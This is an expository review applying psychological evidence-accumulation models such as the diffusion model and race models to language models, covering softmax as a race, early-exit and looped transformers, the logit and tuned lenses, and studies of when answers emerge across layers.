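Teodorescu and Usher could reject some models because they tied each input to the measured brightness of a patch and mixed easy and hard trials at random so that people couldn't adjust their thresholds in advance. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) studied models without such restrictions in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*. They proved that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator can fit any choices and response times if the distributions of drift can take any shape and change with the instructions. For the diffusion model, the proof also requires that the noise within a decision can be arbitrarily small.

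A race model can fit any set of responses if its drifts can take any values on each trial. Suppose every accumulator starts at zero and the threshold is 1. If a person answers Springfield after 0.5 seconds, a drift of 2 for Springfield and zero for Chicago reproduces that response. If the person answers Chicago after 0.8 seconds on the next trial, a drift of 1.25 for Chicago and zero for Springfield reproduces that one. Choosing drifts this way for every response reproduces the data perfectly. The two drifts on each trial depend on each other here, whereas the linear ballistic accumulator draws them independently. But Brown and Heathcote cite a 1993 theorem by Dzhafarov showing that independent accumulators can also produce any reasonable set of response-time distributions.

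Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models* that this result is unsurprising. They argued that a model with infinitely flexible distributions can fit anything, and that this is why nobody had proposed one in over half a century of research. But they agreed that some assumptions in current models need more scrutiny.

The reply is right about the published models, which use specific distributions and can fail. But whether a model can fail then depends partly on a choice made for convenience. Brown and Heathcote say they chose normally distributed drifts because the mathematics is manageable and most other models did the same. If the model doesn't fit, the shape of the distribution may be wrong even though the idea of a race is correct.

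*Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (Nicenboim and Vasishth, 2017) compares two theories of how people find the subject of a verb when reading German sentences. In one sentence, a philanthropist who had greeted a director's assistant later sat on a donations committee, and the reader has to work out who did the greeting. In one theory, this is a race in memory between the philanthropist, the assistant and the director. In the rival theory, retrieval takes equally long whichever noun comes to mind, but readers sometimes notice a mistake and spend extra time repairing it. Correct retrievals took longer than incorrect ones. A race model with equally noisy accumulation for all the nouns fitted this pattern less well than the rival theory, but a race model with more noise for the wrong nouns fitted as well as its rival. A noisy accumulator with a low average rate wins mainly when it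 happens to be fast, so errors can be quick.

In the Illinois example, a start of 0.4 with a drift of 0.8 gives a finishing time of 0.75, and so does a start of zero with a drift of 1.33. Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, proved that a linear ballistic accumulator without random starting points can exactly match the predictions of the standard version. This holds even when each drift distribution is restricted to a single peak and must stay the same when instructions change from speed to accuracy. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model without random starting points also closely matched the original, with as much noise within each decision. A good fit therefore cannot show that starting points vary, unless there are independent grounds for the assumed distribution of drifts.

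### What makes a race model testable

Researchers can now easily fit variants of these models. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained one neural network to estimate parameters for more than 14.6 billion configurations of accumulator models, then adapted it to the linear ballistic accumulator. Some parameters, including the variability of drift, remain hard to estimate from data. Huang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates don't establish that a model's assumptions are adequate. Because so many variants are available, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

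Choices without response times are an even weaker test. A race model with a separate adjustable drift for each passage can match the share of Chicago answers after every passage, but so can many models without accumulation. Even a language model's softmax step can be rewritten as a race.

A race model becomes testable when researchers fix the shape of its drift distributions in advance and specify which parameter each change in the task may affect. It also helps to measure evidence strength separately from the choices the model has to explain, as Teodorescu and Usher did with brightness. The most informative predictions hold for any parameter values, such as the prediction that an independent race won't slow down when a wrong answer gets stronger. When a prediction depends on the parameter values, researchers should estimate them in one set of conditions and test the model in another.

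In the Illinois example, suppose earlier data show that Springfield starts at 0.4 with a drift of 0.8 and Chicago at 0.1 with a drift of 1.0. The model predicts Springfield at a threshold of 1 and Chicago at 2. If the answer is still Springfield at the higher threshold, the model is wrong. But if researchers can choose new drifts after seeing the result, they can fit the model to either answer.

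## What could count as evidence, time, noise and threshold in a language model

When psychologists fit an accumulator model to a person's choices, they have a fair idea of what its parts stand for. Time is measured in seconds, evidence comes from a display or from memory, and noise accounts for why a person responds differently to the same display on different attempts. A language model has no obvious equivalent for some of these parts, so researchers have to specify in advance which quantity represents each one. If they choose after seeing the language model's answers, they can probably find a mapping that fits.

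### Three candidates for time

Time could run over the layers of the network, over the pieces of a prompt, or over the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Each choice largely determines the other parts:

| Time | Evidence | Starting point | Randomness during the decision | What ends the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Each layer's change to the log-odds margin | Margin at the earliest layer | None | The last layer |
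| Pieces of the prompt | Change in the margin after each piece | Margin for the question alone | None | The end of the prompt |
| Written reasoning | Change in the margin after each step | Margin before any reasoning | The random draw of each token | The model stops writing |

If layers are the time steps, evidence builds up through further processing of the same text rather than from new information, since the whole prompt is available from the first layer. Each increment depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, whereas drift and noise in the diffusion model do not depend on the current total. The layers also have different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect a constant drift. Finally, an accumulator's future is supposed to depend only on its present total, but two residual streams with the same margin between Springfield and Chicago can differ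 in thousands of other ways and produce different answers.

The prompt is the most natural choice for studying overrides. The stored answer's lead is the starting point, and each passage, tool report or hint is a piece of evidence. But this assumes that the model carries a running total from one piece to the next. A transformer doesn't have to, because attention at the final position can read every earlier token again and reweigh an early sentence in light of a later one.

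Written reasoning comes closest to the human case, since the model itself ends the process and each randomly drawn token affects everything after it. However, each step depends on the ones before it, so ten steps are not ten independent observations. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) counts each reasoning step as one piece of evidence, which it calls "a modeling decision". It predicts that accuracy falls with the number of steps on items where the model is unsure how reliable its evidence is. In a diffusion model, such a decline would require a drift toward the wrong answer or a starting point that already favored the right one.

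### An ordinary forward pass resembles a decision at a deadline

A forward pass runs the prompt through all the layers once. A model with 32 layers applies all 32 whether the question is trivial or the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and no step checks whether there is enough evidence yet.

Psychologists have a version of the diffusion model for this situation. Bogacz and colleagues use the term "interrogation" for experiments in which people must respond at a signal rather than when they are ready. In this version, the person gives whichever answer the accumulated evidence favors when the signal comes. If the number of observations is fixed in advance and both answers are equally likely at first, no other policy makes fewer errors.

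Without thresholds, the total at time T has the mean x0 + vT and the standard deviation s√T, as before. It is also normally distributed, because the noise consists of independent, normally distributed steps, as Moehlis, Brown and colleagues set out in *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*. The probability that it lies above zero is therefore

P(+) = Φ((x0 + vT) / (s√T))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

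In the earlier example, Chicago is the upper answer, x0 = −0.5, v = 0.5 and s = 1. At a deadline of T = 1, the drift has canceled the head start, so the probability of Chicago is Φ(0), or 0.50. At T = 4, it is Φ(1.5/2), or 0.77. At T = 0.25, it is 0.23. An early deadline favors the stored answer because the drift from the passage has had little time to offset the head start.

If the deadline never varies, we cannot separate the starting point from the drift. A neutral start with a drift of 0.375 also gives Φ(1.5/2) at T = 4, the same 0.77. The two cases differ only at other times. At T = 1, for instance, the neutral start gives 0.65 instead of 0.50. A language model's final answers all come from the same depth, so we cannot tell from them whether it started with a bias toward Springfield or gave the passage less weight. It also has no response times, which helped to separate these explanations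 in people.

The final margin gives some indication of how a process ended. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* points out that a diffusion process with thresholds finishes every trial with the same difference in evidence between the chosen and the rejected option. A process stopped by a deadline can finish with any difference. A language model's final margins vary from prompt to prompt, as expected if a deadline stops the process.

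### Early-exit and looped models have a stopping rule

An early-exit model reads an answer from an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers if the answer passes a test, commonly that its probability reaches a set level. With two possible answers, a probability of at least 0.9 means a margin of at least log 9, or about 2.2, between their log-probabilities. An early-exit model with this test therefore has the diffusion model's two thresholds, at ±2.2.

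Looped models, which apply one block of layers several times, also offer a more regular time axis, because every step uses the same weights. Ouro, a family of looped language models, runs its block four times, and a small gate produces an exit probability after each loop. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the model selects the first loop at which the cumulative exit probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.3 every time, the cumulative probability is 0.30 after one loop, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three, so a threshold of 0.6 selects the third loop. This is an accumulator with a threshold, but it accumulates exit probability rather than support for either answer.

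Pagadala (2026) notes in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that Ouro's released code runs all four loops before picking which one to read from. A looped model's halting mechanism also differs from a human threshold, which a person can raise without changing the evidence they receive. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), the mechanism determines which loops receive feedback during training, so it shapes the states it later selects from.

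In *LEV*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built models that stop at different depths for different questions. LEV answers questions with a fixed set of options and generates no text. It reruns the layers of a looped model (two sizes of Ouro and the two-loop Nanbeige4.2-3B) and scores the options after every loop with the same output step. Training averages the error over all loops so that each loop yields a usable answer. After each loop, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the current answer matches the one the model would give at full depth, and LEV stops if this estimate exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues chose the threshold so that at least 98 percent of the answers matched the full-depth ones, so setting it did not require knowing the correct answers.

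On 231 questions from a benchmark called JevBench, the accuracy of the 2.6-billion-parameter version rose from 63.2 percent after one loop to 71.0 after two, 75.3 after three and 76.2 after four. With the stopping rule, it used an average of 1.2 loops on easy questions, 2.4 on standard ones and 3.0 on hard ones. Across the three models, stopping early reduced computation by 15 to 24 percent and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a final test set that Song and colleagues examined only once, it reduced computation by 13 to 22 percent and accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Choosing the number of loops for each question helped only slightly, however, since a fixed mixture of loop counts with the same total computation was only 0.1 to 0.9 points less accurate on that test set.

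A diffusion model with fixed thresholds takes longer over hard questions. The most direct counterpart of those thresholds is a confidence level chosen for accuracy on labeled questions, but on the Ouro models this did no better than a fixed mixture of depths. When the 2.6-billion-parameter version stopped after one loop, it was right 94.8 percent of the time on the kind of questions used to set the level and 78.9 percent of the time on questions from new sources, though its confidence was almost the same. The sequential probability ratio test controls errors because its running sum is the log-odds of being right, which LEV's margin after one loop is not, at least on unfamiliar material.

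Confidence still worked as a signal once Song and colleagues set its threshold the same way as the logistic regression's, coming within 0.2 points of the full stopping rule. Pagadala also found that the method of choosing thresholds mattered a great deal. On 8,517 test questions, a trained stopping rule saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-loop budget than Ouro's own gate when the limit on lost accuracy was strict, but 2.2 points less when the limit was looser.

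Ordinary transformers don't seem to benefit from extra time in this way. Song and colleagues repeated eight middle layers of a standard model, behind gates that started at zero and could open during training. The gates stayed nearly closed, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. In a drift-diffusion model with a neutral start, more time at the same drift always improves accuracy, so a standard model's layers are probably not interchangeable steps of one accumulation process.

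Looped models also show why raw logits make poor accumulators. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, separate each change in the scores into a part shared by all answers and a part that changes the gaps between them. A shared change could carry an answer past a race model's threshold without affecting which answer the language model prefers, so the difference between logits is a safer measure of evidence.

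Even when the gaps change, the answer often stays the same. Luo and Yu compared the earliest checked depth at which the leading answer matched the final one with the depth at which its lead exceeded the largest change still to come in any gap. On average, the second depth came later by 22 to 34 percent of the model's full depth. Many of the remaining changes favored the leader or a rival too far behind to overtake it. The comparison used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. It also requires the final scores, so it describes completed runs and is not itself a stopping rule.

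### Softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to a race

Ordinary token sampling can also be described as a decision process. Suppose each answer has an alarm clock with a constant chance of ringing at each moment. The clock for answer i has the rate λᵢ = exp(logitᵢ), and the first clock to ring determines the choice.

The race formula from the linear ballistic accumulator applies here too. The density for Springfield's clock ringing at time t is λₛ exp(−λₛt), and the probability that Chicago's has not yet rung is exp(−λ꜀t). Multiplying the two and integrating over all times gives

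P(Springfield) = λₛ / (λₛ + λ꜀)

which is the softmax formula. With logits of 2 and 1, the rates are 7.39 and 2.72, and Springfield rings first with a probability of 0.73. The same argument works for a vocabulary of any size.

Popov's *A Poisson Count Race as a Generative Bridge Between Logit and Probit* treats this race as one of a family in which each option produces events at random times and the first to reach a set number of events wins. With a required count of one, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, which choice researchers call the multinomial logit. As the count increases, with the noise rescaled to keep its size constant, they approach those of the probit model, in which each option's strength has normally distributed noise. Popov also cites earlier work showing that a race stopped at a fixed time yields a probit. The deadline formula above has the same form.

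For two answers, quite different processes can therefore give identical choices:

| Process | Values that give Springfield a probability of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| One softmax draw | Margin of 1 |
| Race to one event | Springfield's rate 2.72 times Chicago's |
| Race to two events | Springfield's rate 1.94 times Chicago's |
| Diffusion to thresholds at ±1, neutral start | Drift of 0.5 toward Springfield |
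| Diffusion to a deadline at T = 1, neutral start | Drift of 0.62 toward Springfield |

Someone who knew only that a system answers Springfield 73 percent of the time could not tell whether it had accumulated anything.

When people choose among three or more answers, researchers can use their choices to distinguish some of these processes. Under softmax, adding Peoria as an option leaves the ratio of Springfield's probability to Chicago's unchanged. In a race to several events, adding Peoria reduces the probability of Chicago, the weaker answer, by a larger proportion, so the ratio shifts toward Springfield. For a language model, this test would only confirm that its developers built in softmax, because the ratio stays constant for given logits, however the layers produced them.

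Low temperatures and high thresholds both make choices more consistent, but temperature is not equivalent to a threshold. It changes how consistently a model follows its margin, without adding any evidence. If a diffusion process starts at zero, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the thresholds, and either change raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.88. The effects differ when Springfield has a head start. In the earlier example with x0 = −0.5 and v = 0.5, doubling the thresholds raised Chicago's probability from 0.46 to 0.79. Halving the temperature instead lowers it from 0.46 to 0.41, because it doubles the existing margin in favor of Springfield.

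### Noise when identical prompts give identical logits

Sampling happens after the last layer, so it cannot be the noise in an accumulation process that runs over layers. The forward pass itself has essentially no noise, because the same prompt produces the same logits apart from small numerical differences.

The variation has to come from differences between prompts. In this respect, a language model is closer to the linear ballistic accumulator, which has no noise within a decision, than to the diffusion model. Suppose a researcher writes a hundred passages that all name Chicago as the capital of Illinois but differ in wording. Some will shift the margin more than others, and the spread of these shifts corresponds to s.

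This changes what the deadline formula means. A result of 0.77 now means that 77 percent of the passages produce an override, not that a particular passage has a 77 percent chance of producing one. Under greedy decoding, each passage either always produces an override or never does. The noise also depends partly on the researcher's choice of passages, since a more varied set gives a larger s for the same model.

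### Testing the logit difference as a decision variable

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used variation between items to test what the difference between two answers' logits represents. A large difference might reflect the evidence relevant to the question, or it might be a rough preference score that happens to predict accuracy. They compared the logits with a standard model of confidence from neuroscience, statistical decision confidence, in which a decision rests on a single quantity:

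d = Δ + ε

Δ is the true strength of the evidence for one answer over the other, and ε is noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines the probability that the choice is correct. If the logit difference rises and falls with d, it should show four signatures:

- Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model choose it more often.
- The signed logit difference rises steadily with the signed strength of the evidence.
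- Among items of equal difficulty, a larger difference in either direction goes with higher accuracy.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on errors.

The last pattern is called the folded X, after the shape that the lines for correct choices and errors make on a graph. It arises because strong evidence rarely leads to an error, and when it does, the noise has usually pushed d only just past zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 2 increases the average size of d on correct choices from 1.01 to 2.06 and reduces it on errors from 0.64 to 0.37. A score could predict accuracy well without showing this pattern.

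Kumaran and colleagues tested four models that accept images: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3. In three simple tasks, a model judged which of two noisy patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. At each level of difficulty, the researchers varied details that should not matter, such as the exact noise in a patch or the position of a circle. Gemini writes out its reasoning, and its logits become extreme once it has stated an answer, so the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90 percent of its length and asked for the answer at that point.

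They also asked which of two cities has the larger population. This is closer to the Illinois question because the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Finally, they asked whether two groups of objects in blurred, computer-generated scenes were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present. The table gives the slopes for the folded X. The units differ between rows, so only the signs are comparable.

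| Model and task | Slope on correct answers | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | +48.74 | flat |
| Gemma 3, shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemini, contrast | +13.84 | −19.10 |
| Qwen, city populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, city populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Qwen, counting in blurred scenes | +0.35 | +0.06 |
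| Qwen, objects in blurred scenes | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini, counting in blurred scenes | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Gemini, objects in blurred scenes | +0.62 | +0.14 |

In the simple visual tasks, the logit difference showed the full set of signatures in almost every case. The exception was Gemma 3 on contrast, where the errors showed no trend. Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4 on circle sizes because it was close to guessing. Some models also had strong biases. When the circles were equal, Qwen chose the lower one only about 12.5 percent of the time. In the deadline model, this bias could come from the starting point or from a constant added to the drift, and answers from a single depth cannot distinguish the two.

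Qwen answered only 61.8 percent of the city population questions correctly, and the true population ratio predicted its individual choices poorly, but the folded X still appeared. This is the most relevant result for stored answers because it suggests that the margin reflects the strength of the evidence the model retrieves, even when that evidence is unreliable. However, none of the questions came with a contradicting passage.

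The logit difference also predicted when Qwen would abstain. After the contrast task, the researchers showed Qwen its own answer and told it to abstain unless the answer had at least a 60 percent chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7 percent of trials. Of the answers it kept, 99.95 percent were correct, compared with 92.2 percent of all its answers. Given one trial with an abstention and one without, the size of the logit difference could be used to tell them apart 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the true difference in contrast. Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal because it overlapped by 91.6 percent with a rule that drops the answers with the smallest logit differences. Qwen ranked its answers well but set the cutoff far too high, since 91.2 percent of the answers it withheld were correct and the instructed threshold was 60 percent.

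The full pattern did not appear in the blurred scenes. Larger logit differences still went with higher accuracy at a given level of blur, but on errors they stayed about the same or grew slightly as the image became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as evidence against their account, because blur removes information without favoring either answer, and nobody knows how it should affect d. That is fair, but it means the account can be tested only where researchers can measure the evidence independently. Conflicts between a passage and a stored answer have the same problem. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a model asked which of two items it has seen more often in an experiment, which might mix in familiarity from elsewhere. Chicago's fame could affect the margin in much the same way, whatever the passage contains.

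Another open question is whether the logit difference corresponds to the total x or to the log-odds of being right, which in the diffusion model equal 2vx when s = 1. Both put the items in the same order if the evidence is equally reliable throughout, so both produce all four signatures. They would differ if researchers varied the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. If the logit difference behaved like x, the model would be too confident in unreliable sources.

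None of the signatures requires accumulation. The equation d = Δ + ε describes a single noisy measurement and produces the folded X without any intermediate steps. A diffusion process stopped at a deadline also produces it, with vT in place of Δ when the start is neutral. Kumaran and colleagues say that their conclusion concerns the function of the logit difference, not how the network computes it. A network that compared the two patches in a single late layer would also pass their tests.

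## Whether answers build up gradually across layers

If answers build up gradually, the margin between two answers should grow by similar amounts over many layers. Most of the margin could instead appear within one or two layers. To find out which happens, researchers have to estimate the margin at intermediate layers.

### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist described a simple way to do this in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers:

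1. Run the prompt through the model and save the residual stream at the last position after every layer.
2. Take the vector from one layer and rescale it with the normalization that the model normally applies after the last layer.
3. Compute the dot product of the result with each token's output vector, which gives every token a logit.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

In symbols,

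logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(h)

where h is the residual stream after layer ℓ and W is the table of output vectors, with one row per token. Subtracting Chicago's row from Springfield's gives the log-odds margin at that layer:

margin at layer ℓ = (w_Springfield − w_Chicago) · norm(h)

The margin therefore depends on a single direction in the residual stream, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. After the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. Before that, it gives the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing, according to Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*

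In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readouts usually moved gradually toward the final prediction and often came close to it well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an intermediate layer favored "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to "oregressive". But sometimes the answer became the top prediction only in the last few layers. This happened with the second "plasma" in a prompt that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", although the model only had to copy the word.

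*interpreting GPT* also gives a reason to expect gradual change. Training usually penalizes the squares of a network's weights, so one large change incurs a larger penalty than several small ones. If the penalty grows with the square of a layer's contribution, a shift of 3 incurs a penalty of 9 in one layer but only 1.5 in total when six layers contribute 0.5 each. This favors spreading the change across layers, but it doesn't rule out a computation that needs most of its steps before any answer becomes available.

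### The tuned lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already represents "Springfield" in the same way as the last layer. A network could store the answer in some other form and convert it later. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) therefore adds a learned translation for each layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(Ah + b)

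Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which are trained to make the readout match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. On one prompt given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable readouts before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. The logit lens also gave implausible readouts for BLOOM, another open model.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a question requires an unspoken intermediate step. If a layer represents only that the question concerns Illinois, the tuned lens could turn that into "Springfield" because it is trained to match the final output. The answer would then seem to be present before the model had retrieved it. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for this reason, since they wanted to know how close each layer was to a readable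 answer.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces all the later layers with a linear approximation of their average effect on the output. The logit lens is the special case in which the later layers have no effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that because the Jacobian lens averages over many texts, it shows what a vector tends to produce across contexts rather than what it will produce in a particular one.

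Direct logit attribution asks how much each part of the network added to the final margin. It takes the output of one attention head or feed-forward block and applies the same dot product:

contribution to the margin = (w_Springfield − w_Chicago) · output of the component

As before, this treats the final scaling factor as fixed. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also divides each attention head's contribution among the tokens it read from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these contributions over stretches of a prompt. In the Illinois example, this would show how much of Chicago's lead came directly from the passage and how much from the question. It would miss any influence the passage had by changing what later layers computed.

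### How the readouts can mislead

A poor readout in early layers can make a gradual process look sudden. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the network has not yet rotated its vectors into the output's coordinates. If the margin stays near zero for 20 layers, the network may have no evidence yet, or it may have evidence that the lens doesn't detect.

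The opposite mistake is to see a gradual buildup where there is none. Suppose the network has settled on Springfield by layer 10 with a strength of 4, but in a direction that the lens does not detect. If later layers rotate this direction toward the one the lens reads, the measured margin rises smoothly from 0 to 2.0 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 3.5 after 60 and 4 after 90, even though the network has added no evidence since layer 10.

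The normalization step can also distort the curve. It divides the vector by its overall size, so if later layers double that size by adding information unrelated to the two cities, a margin of 3 shrinks to 1.5. In an accumulator model, this drop would look like leak.

Plots of probabilities exaggerate sudden changes for another reason. Suppose Springfield's logit rises by 2 at every layer while 49,999 other tokens stay at zero. As its logit goes from 6 to 14, its probability goes from 0.01 to 0.06, then 0.31, 0.77 and 0.96. The evidence grows at a constant rate, but most of the increase in probability happens in two layers.

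In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then began to spike at the same layer, and they argue that this contradicts the idea that factual knowledge evolves gradually across layers. However, a constant rise in both logits would also produce spikes in probability, so the spikes don't rule out a gradual process. It is more informative that both answers rise together, because this means that the network first promotes several candidates and that the rise of either one is a poor measure of the margin between them.

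Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose probability has increased since an earlier layer. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only two of the ten models, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and Pythia. One would expect this if correct and incorrect answers gain support at the same time.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed that attribution can mislead when later components erase what earlier ones wrote. If one head adds 2 to Springfield's lead and another removes 1.8 of it, attribution shows two large, opposing pieces of evidence. But the second head may only be erasing the first one's output, in which case the pair amounts to a single piece of evidence of size 0.2. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a measurement in a four-layer model in which later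 components removed about 90 percent of what one head had written. The paper recommends checking attribution with activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Patching also helps distinguish information that researchers can read from information that the network uses. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. The tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" alone retained much of the information about the image, including properties not mentioned in the question. A bend in a margin's path across layers can therefore reflect something irrelevant to the answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that model agents that gave in to a majority still carried their original premise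 in a readable form, so a readable answer need not be the one the model gives.

### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether a competing answer leads for a time before the correct one wins. They compared 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Besides the 42 capitals with a famous rival city, they included 20 where the alternative should not compete, such as Marseilles for France. They also compared questions such as whether a whale is a fish or a mammal with easier ones about animals such as salmon. Other tests covered gender stereotypes and logical arguments whose validity conflicts with what people believe.

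They summarized each path across the layers with two numbers. The change-of-mind measure is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the last layer. For example, if the margin reaches −2 at its lowest, the measure is 2 if the correct answer wins in the end and 1.5 if the wrong answer still leads by 0.5. If the wrong answer never leads, the measure is zero. The time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never does.

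These invented margins between Springfield and Chicago show what the two numbers capture, treating the four listed layers as the whole network:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift, neutral start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Steady drift, head start for Chicago | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 24 |
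| Drift toward Chicago, then Springfield | 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Late switch | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 32 |

The second and third rows have identical scores, although only the second has a constant drift. A high change-of-mind score therefore shows that Chicago led at some layer, but not whether it started ahead or gained its lead over later layers.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a competitor. The clearest examples were questions about capitals. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favored the famous city in its intermediate layers and the capital in its later ones. The smallest model, GPT-2, favored the famous city throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favored the capital throughout. Without a competitor, all three favored the correct answer at every layer.

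The two-stage pattern was most pronounced in mid-sized models, but these models also had higher change-of-mind scores on questions without a competitor, so competition can't fully explain the difference between model sizes. Unreliable early readouts might explain the rest, although Hu and colleagues found similar results with the tuned lens in the models that had a trained one.

Most of these conflicts are between two stored associations, such as Illinois with Springfield and Illinois with Chicago. The gender questions are closer to an override because the prompt supplies the evidence for the correct answer. In one, the model is given "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother" and has to continue "The carpenter is a", where the correct answer contradicts a stereotype. The logical arguments similarly set the premises against existing beliefs. In both domains, questions with a competitor did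 not follow the general pattern of higher change-of-mind scores. The evidence that the wrong answer leads early is therefore weakest where the conflict is most like one between a stored answer and a context answer.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people who typed the 42 capitals that had a competing city, and the response times of 41 people who chose between each capital and its competitor. For the animal questions, they used existing recordings of how 108 people moved a computer mouse toward their answers.

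They first predicted each human measure from four properties of the language model's final layer, including the log-odds margin and overall uncertainty. They then added one measure of the path across layers and tested whether the data favored this larger statistical model. In many cases the data did, for both accuracy and signs of effort such as response time. The advantage also remained when the comparison used a middle layer instead of the final one.

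This is the most direct link between layers and human decision time, but it doesn't show that people and the network use the same process. Many individual measures explained almost none of the variation between questions. The useful ones could reflect how familiar a fact is, since an unfamiliar fact would slow people down and delay a readable answer in the network for separate reasons. Hu and colleagues' results show that the path contains information beyond the final margin. They did not fit a diffusion or race model to the paths, so the results don't show that the margin accumulates at a steady rate.

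### A sudden jump in multiple-choice questions

The pattern is much more abrupt for multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions from each of four datasets, all with four options labeled A to D. At each layer, they ranked the four letters by their logits and averaged the rank of the model's final answer over the 100 questions. They then looked for the layer where this average rank improved most.

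When Qwen was tested on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average rank of the answer it eventually chose went from 2.42 at layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01 at layer 25 of 36. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.87 between those layers and was 0.86 at the last layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the model commits to its answer at layer 25, which they call the hard decision layer.

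Their definition finds such a layer in any model, because even a perfectly gradual improvement has a largest step. What matters is the size of the jump, which differed greatly between models:

| Model | Layer of the jump on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
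| Granite, 2 billion | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe these accuracies in one place as averages over the layers before and after the jump, and in another as values at the jump itself. The ranks, however, come from adjacent layers, so the change in Qwen is abrupt when measured by rank. In Llama and Granite, a substantial part of the improvement came after the jump.

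On a single question, an answer's rank can jump even when the logits drift steadily. If the eventual winner's logit starts 1 below its strongest rival's and the gap shrinks by 0.1 at every layer, its rank stays the same for ten layers and then improves all at once. After it reaches first place, its lead can keep growing without changing its rank.

A jump at the same layer on nearly every question is harder to reconcile with gradual accumulation. An answer that starts 1 behind and gains only 0.05 per layer needs 20 layers to catch up, so questions with weaker evidence should reach the crossing point later, and averaging over a dataset would produce a gradual curve. Qwen's average rank of 1.01 means that nearly all the winners had moved into first place by layer 25. The same layer stood out on all four datasets, including graduate-level questions, which is good evidence that something specific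 happens there.

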